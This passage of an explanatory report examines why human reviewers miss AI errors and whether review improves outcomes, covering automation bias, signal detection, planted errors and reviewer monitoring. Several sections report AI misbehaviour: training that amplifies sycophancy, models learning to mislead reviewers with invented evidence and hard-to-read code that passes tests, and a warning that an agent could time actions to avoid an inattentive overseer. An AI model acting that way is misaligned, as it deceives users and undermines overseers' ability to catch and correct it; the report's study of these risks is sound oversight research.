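Training can also strengthen a bias in the feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a condition under which this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 30% of its answers before this training, but in 60% of the answers that the reward system scores highest. Training towards high scores will then make the model agree more often.

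OpenAI's sycophantic update is a real example of the same pressure. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, but it can't say how much of the problem the ratings caused because it changed several things at once.

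Replacing users with an automated judge does not necessarily solve this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports experiments in which a model was scored against written criteria. When the criteria described supportiveness or courtesy in terms of validation and deference, training could make the model more inclined to agree. The paper does not claim that every supportive value has this effect.

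No study in this report has followed the whole loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which tired users approve an agent's actions and a later version, trained on those approvals, takes actions that are harder to review. A company could test for this loop by training two versions of an agent, one on all approvals and one only on approvals that a second, rested reviewer had confirmed. It could then measure how many planted errors fresh reviewers caught in each version's plans.

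Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against independent measures of review quality before training on them. Planted errors could also provide such a measure, if the company trained only on approvals from people who catch them. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment would have failed this check, so the company would have far fewer approvals to train on. It would also have to monitor its users closely to find the attentive ones.

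## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Most testers in Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts approved a dangerous command, but the catch rate doesn't show why. Reviewers may accept a wrong output because a machine recommended it, because errors are so rare that they have stopped expecting them, because they have lost the skill to recognise them, or because the error is hard to find even with skill and full attention. The right remedy depends on the cause. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't help one who can't tell that a statistic is invented.

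### Trusting the machine's answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two explanations for automation bias. People may overlook signs of an error, or they may believe that the machine's judgement is better than their own. That belief can be reasonable. If a model is right 95% of the time and a doctor alone is right 80% of the time, the doctor will make fewer mistakes by always accepting the model's answer than by ignoring it. Relying on the model becomes a bias when the doctor accepts an answer that the patient's record contradicts.

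*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each of 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors were offered sound recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically.

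Doctors offered sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group ranked the right diagnosis highest in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group ranked the right diagnosis highest in only about 62% of the cases where its advice contained errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the second group may never have seen an error.

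No group in the trial worked without AI, so the gap combines two effects. Bad advice misled some doctors, while others may have lacked the good advice that helped the comparison group. Only the first effect is automation bias. Other experiments included a baseline without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites one with 223 health professionals, who did significantly worse with wrong AI advice than without AI.

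Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right rating:

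| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch and colleagues used a simulated AI that gave ratings rather than text. Many people suspect that a language model's confident prose makes automation bias worse, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

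Some experiments find a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the figure was above or below 25%. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so 7% understates how often wrong advice had this effect. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Making their own estimates first may have helped the experts resist the wrong advice.

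How often reviewers accept wrong outputs may also depend on who they are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. The experiment didn't test whether people would notice a problem that the system hadn't mentioned, as a safety reviewer must when a classifier raises no flag.

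### Invented citations in court

A lawyer who signs a court filing can change every word of it, and can usually look up a cited case to check that it exists. Even so, in the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer relied on ten cases that ChatGPT had made up, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about invented material in filings.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts 1,058 American cases in the database by the start of June 2026. Lawyers were responsible for about 40% of them, and people representing themselves for the rest. The worldwide total was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,545 by June 4, 2026, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

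These figures don't measure how often lawyers miss invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing. Part of the growth may come from judges checking more carefully. The database also omits invented citations that neither the court nor the opposing side noticed.

The cases show that the power to correct a draft isn't enough, though the reasons vary. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but fined only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. He may have had too little time to check it, whether or not he trusted the software. In New Mexico, the state's highest court fined a lawyer for a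 murder appeal filing that included police testimony invented by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Looking up case names would not have exposed that error, so someone had to compare the filing with the trial record.

A quick search also misses some false citations. A model may attribute an invented quotation to a real case, and a lawyer who confirms only that the case exists will not catch it. Checking with a second AI tool is also unreliable. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that draw on real documents still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

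The judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake cases to his opinion as an example, with a watermark marking it as not for citation. Westlaw and Lexis, the two largest American legal research services, still imported its full text and added links to the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. They replaced the text with an image a few days later.

### How rare errors raise the miss rate

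A reviewer's catch rate depends on two things that signal detection theory separates. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells good outputs from bad ones, and the criterion is how suspicious an output has to seem before the reviewer objects. Two reviewers with the same sensitivity can have very different catch rates if one objects more readily.

Suppose each output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, on a numerical scale. Acceptable outputs average 0 and wrong ones average 2, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, written *d′*, measures sensitivity. Researchers can estimate it from a reviewer's decisions:

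*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should object whenever the impression exceeds

*c* = *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*.

The rarer errors are, the higher this criterion becomes:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best criterion | Wrong outputs missed | Acceptable outputs rejected |
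|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

Sensitivity is 2 in every row. Given 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, the reviewer in the last row makes about 95 mistakes. Nearly all are misses, but they don't result from carelessness. Lowering the criterion to 1.0 would reduce misses from 90 to 16, but the reviewer would also reject almost 1,600 acceptable outputs. The lower criterion could still be better if misses do more harm than false alarms, because the formula treats them as equally bad. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, the best criterion at a 1% error rate returns to 1.0.

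People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. Training doesn't remove the problem. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets.

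Adding reviewers may not help, because rare errors push everyone's criterion in the same direction. If each reviewer has a probability *m* of missing an error and they decide independently, a majority vote of three misses it with probability

*m*³ + 3*m*²(1 − *m*),

which is higher than *m* whenever *m* is above one half. In the students' data, larger groups did miss more cancerous cells when these were rare. Anthropic's testers each missed about 86% of the dangerous commands, so a majority vote of three independent testers would miss 95%. Blocking a command whenever any one of the three objected would reduce that to about 65%, but would also produce more false alarms.

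Attention can also decline over time. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls it well documented that people watching for a rare signal detect it less often the longer they watch. This could be a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion for reporting the signal, or both, and a company needs the false alarm rate to tell which. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5% within a session. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. If that refusal rate instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, their sensitivity stayed at about 0.9.

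Reviewers can also become more likely to reject correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers, using records of varying length on how a piece of work was done. With longer records, the models still caught nearly all the planted errors, but the share of correct work they rejected rose by 21 percentage points. The models were always shown the evidence of each error, so the result doesn't apply to hidden errors, and human overseers might react differently.

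### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge's irony of automation is partly that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people's skills in practice, and leaves them to deal with its failures, which are often the hardest cases.

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that this now applies to AI agents, and summarised their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them, so the user takes shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests. The user gets less practice at looking for evidence and considering alternatives, and gradually loses track of what the agent is doing. When the agent fails, the user has to make a difficult judgement with weaker skills and little knowledge of the situation. Beginners may be worse off, because they may never learn to do the work themselves.

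The evidence for the last steps is thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss and reduced vigilance, programmers' accounts of their own declining attention, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. But brain connectivity during essay writing does not measure how many errors someone catches, and programmers may misjudge their own decline.

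The experiment with radiologists suggests why skill loss could go unnoticed. The least and most experienced readers differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the AI was right, but by almost 26 when it was wrong. A hospital with a usually reliable system could therefore lose much of its expertise with little change in overall accuracy. However, the experiment compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that experts become like novices after years of working with AI. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months, measure how many planted errors they caught at the start and end, and compare them with colleagues who worked without AI.

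One objection Mitchell and colleagues address is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a longer plan. They add that agents are improving faster than scientists can study their effects. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that it will fail.

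Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that users need sound judgement to assess an explanation and no screen design can eliminate the fatigue of a long session. Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments support both sides. Selected evidence helped novices with difficult sentences, but practised raters did not benefit significantly.

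The remaining objection is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail them. Signal detection theory also suggests that better models can reduce harm while making the human check less useful. In the table above, reducing errors from 10% to 1% of outputs cuts the number that reach users from 540 to 90 in every 10,000 outputs, but the share of errors the reviewer catches falls from almost half to a tenth.

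### Errors that survive a careful check

Review works well when the reviewer knows from another source what the output should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was at the appointment can recognise a wrong word, and errors were common enough for reviewers to expect them. Omissions are harder to find because the doctor has to notice that something is missing.

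People also defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Training may make this worse by teaching a model to produce errors that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained each model with reinforcement learning, using automatic scores that imitated human approval.

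They then asked people to judge answers from before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers:

| Task and source of the training score | Before training | After training |
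|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers had hardly become more accurate. On the questions in the first row, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have produced an error rate of 50%. This suggests that the readers had lost almost all ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and had not just become more willing to accept answers.

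After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs also became harder to read, so the students relied on tests, and wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while an earlier version that the students found easier to reject had passed 58.3%. Lack of effort doesn't explain why reviewers accepted more wrong outputs, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540).

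Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious weakness in the experiment when they examined its code, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. During training, the question-answering model saw only the beginning of each passage, which in about 88% of cases was too little to determine the right answer. The program that scored its answers didn't see the passage at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound right.

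Chandna and colleagues reran the training from the second row of the table with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70%. They didn't repeat the human judgements or rerun the other two settings. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the training score rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result.

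Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the information to imitate human judges who have no time to check a long document, and that shortening texts is common in training software. Their human results remain good evidence that attentive people can fail to recognise a persuasive wrong answer, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed models to mislead people, but doubt that the experiment shows how large the effect is when companies train on paid raters' judgements.

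Later research has found a similar effect with AI judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training a model to satisfy three judges at once didn't change its accuracy, but the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%. A fourth judge not used in the training also accepted wrong answers more often. In a smaller test, a judge that had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. The evidence on whether answering first helps human reviewers is mixed, and the method can only work on problems they can solve themselves.

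### Planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake that an organisation inserts into the material a reviewer checks, to see whether the reviewer catches it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or get more training. Planted errors also make reviewers see mistakes more often, which could lower the amount of evidence they need before flagging one.

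Epping and colleagues tested this second effect with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users got immediate feedback on those. The rest were the real work, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. The change mainly shifted their criterion for calling a cell cancerous, which is useful if a miss is worse than a false alarm.

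Reviewing planted cases also takes time. If they made up a third of all reviews, the team of nine safety reviewers in the earlier example would need four or five more people to handle the same number of real flags.

Some users gave a probability on a slider instead of answering yes or no. Epping and colleagues averaged nine people's answers for each image and corrected the average with a formula fitted to the known images:

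ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *β*,

where *p* is the group's average, *f* is the corrected probability, and *α* and *β* stretch and shift the scale. The groups had been too cautious. In one set of results, when their average was between 29% and 43%, about three-quarters of the images actually showed cancerous cells. With cancerous cells making up 20% of the known images, groups that answered yes or no missed 28%. Groups that used the slider missed about 9% after the researchers had corrected both the individual answers and the average, with false alarms at only about 3%. Correcting the individual answers alone backfired, and the groups then missed more than half.

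These results come from cell images, where the correct answer is clear and a fifth of the cases were positive. In reviews of language model output, planted errors have to resemble the errors that reviewers miss. If every planted command deletes a whole disk, reviewers may learn to catch only obvious disasters. An organisation also has to stop a planted error from taking effect when someone approves it.

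A few planted errors aren't enough to judge one reviewer. If a reviewer catches 15 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 51% and 91%. Combining results across a team gives a more reliable figure sooner, and managers can use it to improve the process without ranking individuals.

### Warnings, breaks and practice without AI

In the trial in Pakistan, doctors who had learned to evaluate AI critically still did worse with flawed advice, which suggests that general training isn't enough. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't rule out that the training reduced the damage.

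A more specific warning did help in a later trial with 72 trained doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the doctors saw six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

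The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the light. The light also gave doctors new information about which recommendations were wrong, so they may have become better informed without becoming more vigilant. Other models may easily detect an error that researchers have inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they would be less useful when all the models share the same mistake, because the light could then turn green for a wrong answer.

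Mitchell and colleagues propose compulsory breaks, shifts that divide long tasks between several people, and rotation between work with and without AI. They base these proposals on earlier research and don't test them. The European Union's data protection supervisor also wants organisations to give reviewers enough time. Breaks should help if long sessions make reviewers worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. They may do little if reviewers have become less ready to flag outputs because errors are rare, since errors will be just as rare after the break.

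Rotation could address both fatigue and skill loss, but only if the new task differs enough. A safety reviewer who moves from one queue of mostly harmless conversations to another gets variety but little practice at recognising danger. Regular work without AI is more promising for maintaining skill, and it lets an organisation see what its staff can still do unaided. It also reduces output, so a manager judged on speed has a reason to cancel it whenever the team is busy.

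### Monitoring the reviewers

Software can also monitor for signs that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews become shorter while the approval rate stays constant, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less as the day goes on, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise.

Review time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a reviewer may speed up from fatigue or experience. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people spent at least as long on the more misleading answers and still accepted more errors, so timing them would not have revealed the problem. A record of what the reviewer consulted is more informative. A law firm could check whether anyone had opened each case cited in a brief, although opening a case doesn't prove that anyone read it.

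Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate reviewers' performance. Reviewers who know that the software measures time may leave each case open longer without reading it, and those who know that it counts disagreements may object to harmless outputs. Both behaviors would improve the measurements while making the reviews worse.

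Individual users have no employer to monitor them, so the company that makes the agent would have to do it. That company would learn when each user is tired and likely to approve anything, and could then suggest a break or postpone a risky action. But Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could time its actions to avoid notice, and records of inattentive users would be ideal training data for this.

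## Whether human review improves the result

Reviewers sometimes change outputs that were already right. If these wrong overrides outnumber the errors that reviewers correct, the system would have been more accurate without review. Catching a large share of errors is therefore not enough to show that review helps.

### Corrections and wrong overrides

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Two kinds of error remain after review: those the reviewer left in place, *e*(1 − *h*), and those the reviewer introduced, (1 − *e*)*f*. The combined error rate is

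*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

This is lower than *e* only if

*eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs. The table shows what happens to 10,000 outputs:

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 580 (5.8%) |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 (3.9%) |
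| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 (2.4%) |

Review reduces errors only if the model's error rate is above *f*/(*f* + *h*), which is 3.2% for this reviewer. A company that improves its model from 5% errors to 1% but keeps reviewing the same way ends up with more than twice as many errors as the model makes alone. For review to reduce errors at the 1% rate, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than 0.6% of correct outputs.

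For written answers, *h* is usually lower than the catch rate, because noticing an error is easier than fixing it. A reviewer who notices 75% of errors and fixes 80% of those corrects 60% of all errors. A false alarm does not reduce accuracy if the reviewer replaces a correct sentence with another correct one.

The example also assumes that *h* and *f* stay the same as errors become rarer. Reviewers who expect fewer errors tend to object less often, which lowers both. The ideal reviewer in the earlier signal detection example adjusts perfectly and reduces 100 errors in 10,000 outputs to about 95. Overriding out of habit, or because a form always asks for a correction, can easily cancel that small gain.

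The same reviewer can reduce errors if the cases are chosen well. Suppose software selects 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs for review, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. Their error rate is 6%, which is above the break-even point, and review cuts the 60 errors to about 43. With the 40 errors in the unreviewed outputs, the total is about 83, compared with 100 without review and 238 if the reviewer reads everything.

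### When mistakes have different costs

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Let *L* be the loss from an error that the reviewer could have corrected, *W* the loss from a wrong override and *R* the cost of reviewing one output. Review is worthwhile if

*ehL* > (1 − *e*)*fW* + *R*.

Suppose one in 100,000 of an agent's commands would destroy a company's only copy of its customer records, a loss of $10 million. A reviewer who stops 60% of these commands prevents an average loss of $60 per command reviewed. If each review costs $1, and the reviewer also blocks 2% of harmless commands at a cost of $5 per wrong block, review costs an average of $1.10 per command. Review is therefore worthwhile, even though the reviewer wrongly blocks about 2,000 harmless commands for every destructive command the agent issues.

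A tired reviewer who stops only 5% of these commands still prevents a loss of $5 per command. But if the disaster would cost $1 million, the figure drops to 50 cents, and the review costs more than it saves. The savings also depend on what other checks are in place. If a classifier has already stopped 89% of the dangerous commands and people catch 5.2% of the rest, as in Anthropic's experiment, human review prevents only about 57 cents of loss per command, even when the disaster would cost $10 million.

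Rare disasters therefore justify review only if the reviewer has a realistic chance of stopping them and no cheaper safeguard would stop them first. A wrong override can also lead to a disaster. When a safety reviewer dismisses a correct flag about a planned attack, *W* is far larger than the cost of one more investigation.

### What experiments on people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

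People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23), though results varied widely. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two on decisions between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They appeared to do better on creative tasks such as writing (*g* = 0.19), but that difference could be due to chance.

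An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows how much depends on the person's own ability. Participants used an AI that was right 73% of the time in two tasks, with the same type of screen:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

On the birds, the error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so participants must have avoided at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, it rose from 27% to 31%, so they must have made mistakes on at least 5% of the cases that the AI got right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

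The average of −0.23 may exaggerate the losses. Experimenters pick the better of two scores after the fact, and that score is sometimes higher by luck, which makes it harder to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight, also points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the experiments measured average accuracy, but as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, a person may still be worth including if they prevent a few very serious errors.

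Few of those experiments involved language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. The findings are similar. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.35). Without the most unusual experiments, the second figure shrinks to −0.20.

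Only 171 of the 1,955 results could contribute to that second figure, because the other experiments never tested the AI alone. More than 90% of the evidence can show whether AI helps people but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone, which a company needs to know before it pays for reviewers. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of its models are probably well behind current ones.

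Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, but Google DeepMind's fact-checking study is consistent with it, since people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where the AI was least confident. Experiments that included explanations also reported larger gains over people working alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. A gain over people working alone also doesn't show that people caught more of the AI's errors.

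Some experiments do find that people improve on a language model's results. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly by themselves, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also did better than they had by themselves, even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone. The paper attributes this to skill in getting information from the model, checking for errors and deciding how far to rely on it. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a finished answer has less opportunity to use that skill. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models, so it left more errors for people to correct.

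Results in medicine are mixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians working with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. The quality of clinical documents improved, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the average results are poor because researchers have paid too little attention to human learning. Reviewers who never find out which of their overrides were right have little chance to improve. But practice may not be enough. Researchers writing in *The Parliament Magazine* report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when given an explanation of how the algorithm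 worked.

### Call screeners and a faulty risk score

The best-known evidence that reviewers can resist a wrong recommendation comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a program that scores each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the child. If the score for the predicted risk of the child's removal from home was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

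A software fault replaced some of the data with zeros, so the program displayed wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers investigated 66% of all calls that the program marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked wrongly.

The call workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families, and opened a case after more than half of the visits where the score should have been higher and 15% of the other visits. This suggests that the call workers had recognised real need.

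De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they had heard the call, could open the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The researchers don't know whether staff hired later would do as well. The program also gave no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from opening the records.

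The study can't establish that human review improved decisions overall. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. The recalculation sometimes used details that the county had updated since the call, such as who was suspected of the abuse. De-Arteaga and colleagues also had no comparison group in which the program decided alone. The published rates don't show how often workers wrongly overrode a correct warning about a child in danger.

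*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

Random overrides are more harmful than they may seem. If a reviewer reverses a random share *r* of yes-or-no decisions, *h* and *f* both equal *r*, and the combined error rate becomes *e* + *r*(1 − 2*e*). Reversing one decision in ten at random therefore raises a 10% error rate to 18%.

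An organisation could respond to such a result by letting only its best reviewers override the system. It would need to test them on new cases first, because some reviewers with the best records will have been lucky.

### Overrides that follow the reviewer's preferences

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues cite earlier research on selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs. In one experiment, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They showed no general bias towards trusting an algorithm, but they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Advice from a human expert had a similar effect,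 so removing the algorithm would not have solved the problem.

Professionals can show a similar pattern. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a mock system that recommended where to act. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these can correct a bad recommendation, but they will seldom change a mistaken judgment of their own because the system recommended something better.

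Gaudeul and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had already done arithmetic problems or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

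The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone, with a "generic" AI or with a "fair" AI. The generic AI used gender and nationality in its predictions, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair AI used neither characteristic. Participants saw how much weight the AI gave each characteristic, and those with the generic AI read a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

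Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference but did not remove bias over nationality. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians, so human oversight failed to block the AI's bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their data support a more limited conclusion, that participants' preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

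Participants also often went against the advice, choosing the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time even when its preference was clear. Most would have earned more by always following either system, and participants with AI advice earned no more than those without it. But the researchers did not test the AI on applicants outside its training data, so the experiment may exaggerate how much money the overrides cost.

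A biased reviewer can improve average accuracy while making some people worse off. Suppose a system has a 5% error rate for each of two equally large groups, and the reviewer corrects 60% of the errors in both. If the reviewer wrongly overrides no correct decisions for the first group and 4% of them for the second, the overall error rate falls to 3.9%, but the second group's rate rises to 5.8% while the first group's falls to 2%. An organisation has to calculate *h* and *f* separately for each group to detect this.

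### Why override and agreement rates mislead

The rate at which reviewers override a system does not show whether they reduce errors, though organisations often record it because it is easy to collect. Suppose two teams each review 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, and each changes 400, an override rate of 4%. The first team corrects 400 errors and leaves 100. The second corrects 20 errors but introduces 380 new ones, so it ends up with 860.

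Reviewers can also agree with a model more often for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with judges feeling safer from blame because they could point to the recommendation if the defendant later committed a crime. A reviewer who approves a model's output for that reason adds no independent check.

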